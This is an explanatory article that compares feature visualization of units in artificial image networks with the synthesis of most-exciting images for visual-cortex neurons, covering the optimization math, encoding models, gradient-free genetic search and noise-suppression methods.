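# Feature visualization in artificial networks compared with most-exciting-input synthesis for real neurons

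## Two procedures for finding what excites a unit or a neuron

Feature visualization and most-exciting-input synthesis both produce an image that makes a chosen target respond as strongly as possible. The target is a single unit in an artificial neural network, typically one that classifies photographs, for feature visualization, and a single neuron in the visual cortex of an animal such as a mouse or macaque for most-exciting-input synthesis. In both procedures, a computer usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the response. The resulting image is a clue to the pattern that the unit or neuron detects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat the two as one family of methods called activation maximization, and the mathematics is largely the same. The procedures differ in what researchers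 can know about the target beforehand and in how they use the image.

### What counts as a response

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple elements arranged in layers. Much of the literature calls these elements neurons, but "unit" distinguishes them from living cells. A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. After training, a given image always produces the same number in a given unit, called the unit's activation. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, a sheet of units called a channel applies the same weights at every position in the picture. Feature visualization can target a channel instead of a single unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of their images in *Feature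 Visualization* for channels.

A neuron's response is harder to define. Neurons fire brief electrical impulses, and the classic measure is how much the firing rate changes when the animal sees the image. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) instead used a fluorescent signal that follows a cell's activity in mice, and summed it from 50 to 550 milliseconds after an image appeared. With either measure, showing the same cell the same image twice gives two different numbers. Some of this variation has nothing to do with vision, so the model in the mouse experiments had to account for the animal's running speed and pupil width. "The neuron's response to an image" therefore means an average over repeated showings.

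### The objective

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, and f(x) for the target's response to it. Activation maximization is then the problem

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ], over all images x with ‖x‖ ≤ c.

"Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and x* is that image. R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty that is high for images the researcher wants to avoid. One common choice adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes R large for speckle and small for smooth shapes. The number λ, zero or greater, sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the response. The norm of the image, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and c is its upper limit. If zero stands for mid-grey, with brighter pixels positive and darker ones negative, the norm measures contrast.

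Without the cap, the problem may have no solution, because for many targets the response keeps rising as the contrast of a good image increases.

Researchers fill in the general form differently. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fix the norm and use no penalty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune write out the penalty and leave the cap implicit. Walker and colleagues smooth the image during the search instead of subtracting a penalty. They then bring all their images to the same average brightness and contrast, so that no image can excite a neuron more just by being brighter or having higher contrast.

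### A target with a formula, and targets without one

Suppose the response is a weighted sum of the pixels:

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

There is one weight per pixel, so w can itself be displayed as an image, and engineers call it a filter. Leave out the penalty (λ = 0). Geometry gives w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the filter and the image when one treats both as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when the two arrows point the same way. The best image is therefore the filter itself, scaled up or down until it meets the cap:

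x* = c·w/‖w‖, with response f(x*) = c‖w‖.

For an image of two pixels with weights w = (3, 4) and a contrast cap of 10, the norm of w is 5, so the best image is (10/5)·w = (6, 8) and the response is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. Putting all the contrast into the pixel with the larger weight, (0, 10), gives a response of 40.

The maximizing input stays the same if the sum then passes through an increasing function, since whatever maximizes the sum also maximizes the result. Neuroscientists call this a linear-nonlinear model, and for decades it was a standard description of cells early in the visual pathway. When Walker and colleagues ran their image synthesis on a linear-nonlinear model of a neuron, it produced a smoothed version of the neuron's linear receptive field, the map of where light excites the cell and where it inhibits it. Similarly, Erhan and colleagues note that the maximizing pattern for a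 unit in a network's first layer is proportional to the unit's filter, so one can read the pattern from the weights.

Deeper units and most cortical neurons are nonlinear. The gradient of f lists how much the response would rise for a small increase in each pixel. It equals w at every image when f is linear, but for a nonlinear target it changes from image to image. For example, brightening a pixel may raise the response when its neighbours are dark and lower it when they are bright. Walker and colleagues tested for this by computing the gradients of their network model across the whole image set. The gradients pointed in several independent directions, where a linear-nonlinear model allows only one. In general no formula gives the best image for such a target, and the response may have several separate peaks. Trying every image is also infeasible. The mouse model took pictures of 64 by 36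 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white there would be 2²³⁰⁴ of them, a number with 694 digits.

What remains is to climb. The simplest search, gradient ascent, repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε·∂f/∂xₜ,

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∂f/∂xₜ is the gradient at that image and ε is a small step size. (With a penalty, the search follows the gradient of f − λR.) Each step moves the image a little way uphill. The procedure offers no guarantee that the hill it ends on is the highest one. Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine random images for each unit and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same picture, both for handwritten digits and for patches of natural images 12 pixels square. With patches 20 pixels square the agreement broke down.

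### A shared history

Physiologists were looking for the stimuli that best excite single cells long before gradient-based methods existed. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the traditional way of finding them as a mixture of intuition, earlier studies and luck. Luck helped David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats at Johns Hopkins in 1958. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls a cell that did not respond for three or four hours while they projected spots onto the retina, then fired furiously as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the black dot on the slide, and only when the shadow fell within a narrow range of orientations.

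Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, report on forty-five cells, each studied for two to nine hours. If a cell responded well enough, they mapped its excitatory and inhibitory regions with small spots of light; otherwise, they varied the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus by hand until it did. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit of light along its excitatory region. It did not respond to a horizontal slit, which mostly covered inhibitory regions, or to a large spot covering the whole receptive field. Such a cell is close to the linear case. Hubel later called such cells "simple" and noted that the shape of the receptive field was enough to predict the best stimulus.

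"Complex" cells, however, do not respond as a weighted sum of pixels would. One of Hubel's examples responded to a horizontal bar anywhere in its receptive field but not to a vertical one. Horizontal bars laid side by side can fill the same square as vertical bars, so if the cell computed a weighted sum, its responses to the two sets would have to add up to the same total.

Wang and Ponce (2022) list the stimuli that physiologists settled on for successive stages of the visual cortex: oriented bars for the primary visual cortex (V1), hyperbolic gratings for V2, curved shapes for V4, and categories such as faces for the inferotemporal cortex. They argue that strong stimuli become harder to pick by hand as neurons respond to more complicated combinations of features, which is the reason to let the cell's responses guide the search.

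That idea is older than deep learning. Harth and Tzanakou published a method called Alopex in 1974, and Tzanakou, Michalak and Harth (1979), in *The Alopex process*, used it on cells in the frog's visual tectum, where feedback from each cell's responses gradually built up a pattern on the screen. Földiák (2001), in *Stimulus optimisation in primary visual cortex*, came closer to the modern procedure by estimating a gradient from a living cell in monkey V1. He added random noise to a base image, recorded the response, and correlated the two over many showings. The correlation served as an estimate of the gradient, so he could strengthen the response by brightening the pixels whose brightening tended to go with stronger firing. Repeated runs on the same complex cell ended in patterns of different phase, with the light and dark stripes in different places, as expected of a cell that responds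 to a line wherever it falls. Both methods need a lot of data. Walker and colleagues cite them among approaches they consider impractical, because an experimenter can collect only a limited number of responses from any one cell.

Erhan and colleagues did not have this problem in 2009, because a network's exact gradient can be computed as often as needed. Their report compares the study of single units with neuroscientists' study of single neurons, including its limitations, and proposes a future comparison between deep units and the higher visual cortex. It cites neither Alopex nor Földiák, so the two fields probably shared the question more than the technique at that point. Later work on networks adopted and refined gradient ascent on pixels, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) credit to Erhan and colleagues in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The technique then passed from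 network research to neuroscience. In 2019, Walker and colleagues cited the 2009 report for the optimization procedure they used to study neurons in the mouse.

### Encoding models and inception loops

Gradient ascent on a neuron requires a gradient, which Walker and colleagues got from an encoding model. This is an artificial network, sometimes called a digital twin, trained on recordings of neurons to predict how each one will respond to a new image. In this case, the recordings were of responses to thousands of photographs. Each neuron has a corresponding output in the model, and maximizing that output is ordinary feature visualization, applied to a network that imitates part of a brain. The resulting image is called the neuron's most exciting input, or MEI, though strictly it is the most exciting input for the model. If f is the neuron's true response and g is the model's prediction of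 it, the search maximizes g, so it can lead to an image where g is too high just as readily as to one where f is high. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks do not necessarily generalize far beyond the kind of images in their training set, and that a synthesized image may well lie outside it.

They therefore tested the synthesized images on the same animals, in a procedure they called an inception loop, after Christopher Nolan's film *Inception*. They first spent a day recording from more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice. Overnight they trained the encoding model and synthesized MEIs for 150 selected neurons per mouse. Over the following days they located the same cells under the microscope and showed each mouse the new images, to see whether each MEI excited the neuron it was made for. Feature visualization doesn't require fitting an encoding model or testing an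 animal again to learn f(x*), because the search computes that value exactly.

### Two ways to test a synthesized image

An activation test checks whether a synthesized image drives the target more strongly than control images do. The last stage of an inception loop is an activation test. A prediction test checks whether a person or a rule can use the image to predict how the target will respond to *other* images.

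Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert examined a unit in GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Simple optimization produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which excites the unit strongly because it was optimized to do so. A reasonable viewer would conclude from this picture that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads, and would wrongly predict that it won't respond to a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. After making several more varied images and looking through photographs that excite the unit, they concluded that it responds mostly to the texture of fur. The first picture would do well on an activation test but would mislead anyone who used it to predict the unit's responses.

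For a linear target, the image that excites it most also predicts its response to any other image. There x* is the filter up to a scale factor, and rearranging the formula gives f(x) = (‖w‖/c)(x*·x) for any image x, so the dot product with x* ranks the responses correctly. Nonlinearity removes that guarantee, since knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its values elsewhere. Walker and colleagues found in mouse V1 that MEIs excited neurons more than linear receptive fields did but predicted responses less well when used as filters. The gap between exciting a neuron and predicting its responses may be wide. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, one neuron in the visual cortex might respond robustly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A synthesized image full of centipede legs could excite such a neuron very strongly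 without giving any reason to expect a response to the bridge.

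## Choosing the target and obtaining something to optimize

The researcher first chooses a quantity for the search to increase. In an artificial network, this can be almost anything the network computes, and the network also provides its gradient. In an animal, the researcher can choose only cells that an electrode or microscope can reach, and must get the gradient from another source because recording a cell's response doesn't provide one.

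### Objectives in a network

Write a_z(i, j) for the activation of channel z at row i and column j of its layer. The narrowest objective in *Feature Visualization* is a single unit, f(x) = a_z(i, j). Only one patch of the image feeds that unit, so the gradient is zero everywhere else in the picture. The channel objective adds up the activations at all positions:

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ a_z(i, j).

A channel has the same weights at every position, so each additional copy of a good pattern raises the channel's summed activation, and the pattern tends to repeat across the image. A broader objective, called DeepDream, sums the squares of all the activations in a layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so units that already respond strongly have the most influence, and the search exaggerates whatever the image already contains.

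The end of a classifier offers two more objectives. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, which measures the evidence for that class in the image. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

To get a picture of "dog", a researcher can maximize either the dog score before softmax or the dog probability after it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from the score. The standard explanation is that a probability depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a network has two classes, dog and cat, each with a score of 5, so that the dog probability is 0.5. Raising the dog score to 8 or lowering the cat score to 2 increases the probability to 0.95. An image with a dog score of 1 and a cat score of −2 also has a dog probability of 0.95, even though it contains less evidence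 of a dog than the starting image did. Networks that classify ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes, so the dog probability can be raised by lowering any of the 999 other scores.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert are not sure that this is the reason. Softmax may instead make the optimization harder. The derivative of pₖ with respect to its own score is pₖ(1 − pₖ), so if a class starts at a probability of 0.001, a small rise in its score raises the probability by only about a thousandth as much. Maximizing log pₖ avoids this problem. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the best image stays the same, but the derivative becomes 1 − pₖ, which is close to 1 at the start. In their experience this worked no better than maximizing the raw probability, which counts against the optimization explanation, though they report no measurements. They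 add that the probability becomes a sensible objective again under a strong image prior learned from photographs.

The objective can be a single unit's activation or a weighted sum of many units' activations, which is a direction in a space with one axis per unit. It isn't obvious which is the better target. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert cite one finding that random directions look just as meaningful as single units, and a later one that single units are interpretable more often. In their own experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did. So there is some evidence for targeting single units, though the difference is one of degree.

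### Objectives in the visual cortex

For a neuron, the simplest objective is its own response, or an encoding model's prediction of that response. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) pursued this objective in macaque V4, as well as the harder one of making one recording site respond strongly while its neighbours stay quiet. A site is one electrode, which may pick up more than one cell. Their earlier paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), set out both objectives for 75 sites in two monkeys.

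They called the first goal "stretch" and the second "one-hot population", after a list of numbers in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If g is the model's prediction and t the target site, the second goal is to

raise g_t(x) while keeping g_j(x) close to g_j(x₀) for every other site j,

where x₀ is the image of random pixels from which the search starts. The predicted response to that noise image serves as the baseline. Like a class probability, this objective depends on the other responses as well as the target's. The baseline closes off the shortcut that may spoil class probabilities, however, because pushing the neighbours below it gains nothing.

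The second goal, one-hot control, was harder to reach even in the model, before any monkey saw an image. Each search ran for 700 gradient steps, and Bashivan and colleagues counted it as a failure if it found no image that the model predicted would drive the target above its response to noise. Among the sites with reliable responses, stretch searches failed for 2 of 45 in one monkey and 1 of 17 in the other, while one-hot searches failed for 16 and 5. Most of the sites had overlapping receptive fields, so a pattern placed to excite the target usually falls within its neighbours' receptive fields too. The comparison is not quite even, because stretch searches had five random starts per site and one-hot searches had one.

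### Matching brightness and contrast

A difference in contrast can hide which of two patterns drives a neuron more strongly at equal contrast. In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4), the best image, (6, 8), gave a response of 50 and the poorer one, (0, 10), gave 40. Doubling the contrast of the poorer image, to (0, 20), raises its response to 80, so an experimenter who compared it with (6, 8) would pick the wrong pattern. Brightness can also mislead, because a neuron whose excitatory inputs outweigh its inhibitory ones may respond more whenever the screen is brighter.

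The two quantities that Walker and colleagues matched across their images were mean luminance and root-mean-square (RMS) contrast. Mean luminance m is the average of the n pixel values, and RMS contrast is their standard deviation:

C = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)² / n ).

If the mean is mid-grey, which counts as zero, the RMS contrast C equals ‖x‖/√n, so fixing the contrast also fixes the norm. The same rule applied to the control images, which included linear receptive fields, photographs behind a mask the size of the MEI, and Gabor patterns. Gabor patterns are patches of stripes that fade out towards the edge, and they are the textbook stimulus for V1.

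They matched contrast after the search had finished. For a linear-nonlinear model the order makes no difference, since the best pattern is the same at every contrast. For a more nonlinear model, the best pattern may change with contrast, so a rescaled MEI is only approximately the most exciting image at its final contrast.

### Exact gradients and noisy responses

In an artificial network, backpropagation, the procedure also used for training, computes the derivative of f with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the layers. Xiao and Kreiman (2019) point out in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* that this requires all the connections and weights, which nobody can measure in a brain with current technology. They also estimate that typical experiments on visual neurons show between 100 and 10,000 images before the recording ends.

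A rough calculation shows how little that is. The crudest way to measure a gradient is to brighten one pixel at a time and record the change in response. In the mouse experiments, each image stayed on the screen for half a second, followed by a blank of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a single pass over the 2,304 pixels of a 64 by 36 image would take about 35 minutes. One pass would not be enough, because a neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same image. Suppose the image evokes 20 spikes on average and brightening a pixel raises this to 21. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model of firing in which the variance equals the mean, a single count typically differs from its average by 4 or 5 spikes. Each image would have to be shown about 160 times before the one-spike difference equaled two standard errors. Measuring the whole gradient this way would take almost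 four days of continuous recording, and gradient ascent needs a new gradient at each of its hundreds of steps.

Researchers have found two practical ways to optimize a stimulus for a real neuron without access to its gradient. They can use the limited number of stimulus presentations to fit a model of the neuron and then follow the model's gradient, or they can use a search method that needs no gradient.

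### Fitting a model of the neurons

Walker and colleagues took the first approach. They showed each mouse 5,000 greyscale photographs from ImageNet once and another 100 ten times each, which takes about an hour and a half at their presentation rate. They used 4,477 of the single showings to train the model, 523 to help choose its settings, and the repeated photographs for the final test.

The model begins with a core of three convolutional layers that turns an image into a stack of feature maps. All the neurons recorded in a mouse share this core, so thousands of neurons contribute to learning the same features. A single neuron supplies fewer than 4,500 training responses, which is probably too few to learn a set of nonlinear features from scratch.

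Each neuron then has a readout of its own. It consists of a position (pᵢ, qᵢ) in the feature maps, a list of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ. If v(p, q) lists the feature values at a position, the readout for neuron i is

oᵢ = h( wᵢ·v(pᵢ, qᵢ) + bᵢ ),

where h(u) = u + 1 for u ≥ 0 and h(u) = exp(u) for u < 0, so that the predicted response never falls below zero. (The full version reads the features at several spatial scales from the same position.) Training sets the position as well as the weights, and so estimates where in the picture each neuron's receptive field lies.

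Two smaller networks correct for the animal's behaviour. When the eye moves, every receptive field moves across the screen with it, and training mice to hold their gaze on a point, as monkeys can, is impractical. One network, the shifter, therefore converts pupil position into a shift (Δp, Δq) that applies to all the neurons' readout positions. The other, the modulator, computes a gain for each neuron from running speed, pupil width and how fast that width is changing. The prediction is the gain times the readout at the shifted position. Without these corrections, the effects of arousal and gaze on a neuron's response to the picture would count as random noise during training.

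The whole model trains together. For a recorded response r and a prediction r̂, training reduces the average of

r̂ − r log r̂,

which suits counts with Poisson noise. Its derivative with respect to the prediction, 1 − r/r̂, is zero when the prediction equals the response. Training stopped when further passes through the data no longer improved the correlation with the 523 held-back responses, resumed with smaller steps, and stopped again by the same rule.

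Walker and colleagues trained four copies of the chosen design, each starting from different random weights, and averaged the copies' gradients during the image search. The copies fit the same data but make somewhat different errors. A pattern that excites only one copy has a quarter as much effect on the average gradient as on that copy's own gradient.

Bashivan and colleagues needed less training for their V4 model because they reused features from AlexNet, a network already trained to classify photographs. They took the features from its third convolutional layer, kept the weights fixed, and fitted only the mapping from those features to the recorded sites. Their data came from 640 images, each showing a computer-rendered object on an unrelated natural background. They used half to fit the mapping and half to test it. This method assumes that linear combinations of the layer's existing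 features can describe V4 responses.

#### Accuracy relative to the noise ceiling

No model can predict noise, so even a perfect one would correlate imperfectly with single responses. Walker and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the 100 repeated photographs. For each neuron, they correlated the average response over nine showings of a photograph with the response to the tenth, across all the photographs, and called the result the oracle correlation. They plotted each neuron's model correlation against its oracle correlation and fitted a straight line through the origin. Its slope was 0.778, so the model reached 77.8% of the estimated ceiling.

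For this calculation they held the shifter and modulator at average values. The oracle uses only which photograph was on the screen, so a model that also used the mouse's running speed could have scored above 100%. The ceiling is probably still a little low, because an average over nine showings contains some noise. The score was also measured on photographs from the same collection as the training images, not on synthesized ones.

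### Choosing 150 neurons per mouse

Walker and colleagues made MEIs for only some neurons. They kept the half with the highest oracle correlations, which removed unreliable responders, and dropped cells within 10 micrometres of the edge of a scanned field, where a slight shift of the microscope could lose them. They then kept only neurons in the top 30% for how well the convolutional model predicted them, relative to the ceiling, and also in the top 30% for the linear-nonlinear model. They ranked the remaining neurons by the gap between the two models' scores, worked down the list, and removed any cell within 20 micrometres of one they had already kept, in case the two were the same cell. This left between 206 and 346 neurons per mouse, and they took the 150 with the largest gaps.

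The 150 neurons are at most 7.5% of the more than 2,000 recorded per mouse. A high success rate for MEIs in this group would show that synthesis works for neurons whose responses are reliable and well predicted by the model, but not how often it would work for a V1 neuron picked at random.

The ranking also matters when the control image is the linear receptive field, because it favours neurons for which the nonlinear model has the largest advantage. These are the neurons whose MEIs are most likely to evoke stronger responses than the control. Walker and colleagues can therefore show that mouse V1 contains neurons whose best stimuli are more complex than a Gabor pattern, but not how common such neurons are. Luck in the original scores is less of a concern, because the animals saw the MEIs in new recordings on later days.

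Requiring a good linear-nonlinear score has the opposite effect. Walker and colleagues wanted each neuron to have a substantial linear part, which makes its linear receptive field a strong alternative to the MEI. But the rule tends to exclude complex cells of the kind Hubel described, since a linear-nonlinear model predicts them poorly. Searches from different random images converged on nearly the same MEI, which Walker and colleagues took as a sign that the selected cells have few obvious invariances (changes to the image that leave the response the same). The selection rule may partly explain this result.

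Network researchers rarely need to select units this way, since every unit responds reliably and exactly. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix with images for all of GoogLeNet's channels.

### Searching without a model

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, using a method called XDream. It changes a code of 4,096 numbers rather than changing pixels directly, and a network trained on photographs turns the code into a colour image. A genetic algorithm, a search modelled on breeding and natural selection, looks for codes whose images make the neuron fire.

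A run starts with 40 codes for blurry grey textures. The monkey looks at a fixed point while each image appears for a tenth of a second. The experimenters count the spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appears and subtract the background rate. The 10 codes with the highest responses carry over unchanged to the next generation. The other 30 codes in that generation are new, and each has two parents from the current one.

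To set each code's chance of becoming a parent, the algorithm expresses its response as a number of standard deviations above or below the generation's average, halves that number, and passes the results through softmax. A code two standard deviations above the average is e (about 2.7) times as likely to become a parent as an average code. A new code takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. Each number then has a 25% chance of mutating, in which case the algorithm adds a random amount to it with a standard deviation of 0.75.

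The cycle repeats for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey will keep its gaze still. This allows at most 10,000 presentations of synthetic images. Ponce and colleagues also mixed reference pictures into each generation to check whether the neuron's responsiveness was drifting.

The procedure doesn't need a gradient, or even an accurate measurement of the neuron's response. Each image appears only once per generation, so a mediocre code may survive because the neuron happened to fire a burst of spikes. But its image appears again in the next generation, and the code is kept only if the response is again strong enough.

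### Trials on network units

Nobody knows the best possible image for a living neuron, so researchers can't judge how good the search is by testing it on neurons alone. Ponce and colleagues therefore first ran the XDream search on CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, treating each unit like a neuron with unknown wiring. They chose 100 units at random from each of four layers and let the search test 10,000 images per unit over 500 generations. Most of the improvement came in the first 200 generations. For comparison, they recorded each unit's response to all 1,431,167 images in a standard ImageNet set, including the photographs used to train CaffeNet.

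In all four layers, most evolved images excited their unit more than any photograph did. One evolved image drove the unit for the class "honeycomb" about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph. But Ponce and colleagues do not describe matching the contrast of the images in this comparison. They only kept pixel values within the displayable range, so part of the advantage may come from stronger contrast or colour.

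First-layer units allow a stricter check, because they compute a weighted sum and their best image can be calculated directly. Here each pixel value is limited to the range 0 to 1, so the best image sets every value with a positive weight to 1 and every value with a negative weight to 0, however small the weight. The evolved images resembled this ideal. If the limit were on the image's norm instead, the best image would be the filter itself.

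The trial did not establish whether the result depended on CaffeNet. The network that turns codes into images had learned to do so from the internal features of AlexNet, which is nearly identical to CaffeNet, and this might have made CaffeNet's units unusually easy targets. Xiao and Kreiman tested this in 2020 by running XDream on five other network designs and on a network with CaffeNet's design that had been trained on photographs of scenes. In nearly every layer they tested, the optimized images again produced higher activation than the best ImageNet photograph. The exceptions were early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where XDream did not reliably beat even the best of 10,000 random photographs.

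A synthesized image can excite a unit more than the best photograph does and still fall short of the unit's maximum. Xiao and Kreiman started some searches from the 20 photographs that each unit responded to most, rather than from random codes. This made no detectable difference in an early layer of CaffeNet but led to somewhat stronger final responses in the deeper ones. In those deeper layers, then, the searches from random codes had not reached the best attainable image.

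#### Optimizers and response noise

The 2020 evaluation also compared the genetic algorithm with finite-difference gradient descent, which estimates a gradient by comparing the responses to slightly different codes, and with natural evolution strategies, a method that samples codes around a central one and moves the centre towards those that score well. With noiseless units, the genetic algorithm did better in two convolutional layers of CaffeNet, while both alternatives did better in its first fully connected layer and in the output layers of CaffeNet and Inception-ResNet-v2.

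The ranking changed when Xiao and Kreiman added noise by replacing each activation with a random count from a Poisson distribution, scaled so that a good photograph would evoke about 20 spikes. The genetic algorithm was now at least as good as both alternatives in all five layers. Natural evolution strategies roughly matched it in the two output layers and did worse in the other three. Finite differences did worse in every layer and often failed to find a good image at all, as expected of a method that depends on small differences between noisy counts.

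Noise also impaired the genetic algorithm. In CaffeNet's output layer, its images were no longer reliably better than the best of an equal number of random photographs. The effect was smaller in the other layers tested. Even when a good photograph evoked only about 5 spikes, the algorithm still found images that activated around half the units in each of these layers more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did. These results make the genetic algorithm a sensible choice for recordings. But the simulated noise was independent between presentations, whereas real neurons also adapt and respond differently as the animal's arousal changes, so XDream probably performs somewhat worse in an animal than in simulation.

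### What each route costs

An encoding model makes better use of recording time when there are many neurons to study. Walker and colleagues showed images to each mouse for an hour and a half, and the model fitted to the responses gave them a gradient for all of the more than 2,000 neurons. They could then query the model any number of times. An XDream run takes up to three hours for a single objective. That objective can cover several cells, and Ponce and colleagues also maximized the average response across an array of up to 32 sites, but a different target requires a new run.

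In return, XDream doesn't rely on a model's predictions, because the neuron itself has responded to every image the search keeps. Xiao and Kreiman compare the choice to one in computer security, where an attacker without access to a network's weights can either train a substitute and attack that, or query the network directly. They suggest combining the two, so that researchers can query a substitute without limit but don't have to rely on its predictions for images unlike its training data.

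## Removing noise with blurring, transformations and frequency scaling

Following the gradient from random noise mostly produces more noise, rather than a picture of what the target detects. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran plain gradient ascent on a network, they got dense, fine-grained patterns that strongly excited the unit but looked like nothing in a photograph. Carefully tuning the step size did not help. If the search ran long enough, some of what the unit detects also appeared, but noise still dominated the image.

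Researchers in both fields suppress this noise with a few simple, hand-designed procedures. Each one makes some images harder for the search to reach, so it can also remove detail that the target responds to.

The procedures are easiest to compare in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, each a set of parallel light and dark stripes. The Fourier transform computes each wave's magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and phase (where they lie). Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and narrow ones a high frequency. A clear sky consists almost entirely of low frequencies. Speckle consists largely of high frequencies, but so do fur, grass and sharp edges, so it is hard to remove speckle without damaging them.

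### Where the noise comes from

Many networks shrink the image as they process it. A convolution with a stride of 2 applies its weights only at every second position, and pooling replaces each small block of values with a single number. Both operations leave a regular pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 block of weights, with 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The target is the sum of all the outputs. With a stride of 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so the gradient is the same 2 by 2 block repeated 64 times. A step along it brightens three pixels in every block and darkens the fourth.

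A larger stride relative to the block of weights makes the pattern worse. ResNet34 and ResNet50, two common image classifiers, contain convolutions whose block of weights covers a single position and whose stride is two. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a convolution uses only a quarter of its input positions, so the other three quarters get no gradient from it.

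Pooling can also add high-frequency noise to the gradient. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each block. If a block holds the values 3, 5, 2 and 4, only the 5 affects the output, so it receives the whole gradient and its neighbours receive none. Average-pooling would give each of the four values a quarter. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the high frequencies in the gradient at successive layers of ResNet50 and found a jump at each max-pooling operation between the network's main blocks. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the high frequencies. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend to a trained one, so a good part of the noise comes from the network's architecture rather than its training.

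Muzellec and colleagues also found that filtering the high frequencies out of a gradient made it only slightly worse at predicting how the output will change after a small change to the image. These frequencies can still harm a search. A step of size ε along the gradient raises the response by about ε times the sum of the squared magnitudes of all the gradient's waves, so every high-frequency wave adds something to the response and, over hundreds of steps, builds up in the image.

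The noise images seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer completely. In both, many tiny changes add up. Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the response changes by 0.001 for each unit of change in any one of them. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the response raises it by 1.5, although no single change is visible. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the noise appears less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert caution that nobody fully understands why the patterns form, but they treat strides and pooling as an important part of the cause.

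A unit really does respond to a noise image. The image is misleading only as a guide to how the unit behaves on ordinary pictures, but people usually make such images to learn about that behavior.

### Total variation and blurring

Total variation is a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels. One version uses squared differences:

R(x) = Σᵢⱼ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ].

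If the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a row of eleven pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a penalty of 10. A row with one sharp edge has a penalty of only 1, so the penalty favours the edge over the stripes. But a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1 has a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the search can reduce the penalty tenfold by blurring the edge. With absolute differences instead of squares, the edge and the ramp both have a penalty of 1, so blurring the edge no longer reduces it. The fine stripes still have a penalty of 10, even if they are exactly what the unit detects.

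Blurring the image after every step suppresses high frequencies much as an explicit penalty would. A blur multiplies the magnitude of each wave by a factor that is close to 1 for low frequencies and smaller for high ones. A penalty of ½kz² on a wave of magnitude z would also multiply that magnitude at each step, by 1 − εk, where ε is the step size. *Feature Visualization* therefore treats blurring as equivalent to a squared penalty whose weight depends on frequency.

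The effect on the final image can be large. If the gradient pushes on a wave with constant strength g, the blurred search repeats

z ← b(z + εg),

and z settles at εg·b/(1 − b). For b = 0.99 this is 99εg, while for b = 0.5 it is only εg. A fine wave can therefore remain faint however long the search runs and however consistently the gradient favours it. Edges suffer along with the noise. Replacing the blur with a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges somewhat better.

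Walker and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with a wide blur and narrowing it step by step, because they observed that the noise depends heavily on the starting image and is strongest at the beginning of the search. Late in the search, b is near 1 for most frequencies, so fine detail can build up. Their MEIs contained more high-frequency detail than the linear receptive fields of the same neurons. They made both kinds of image with the same procedure, so the extra detail must come from the difference between the two models.

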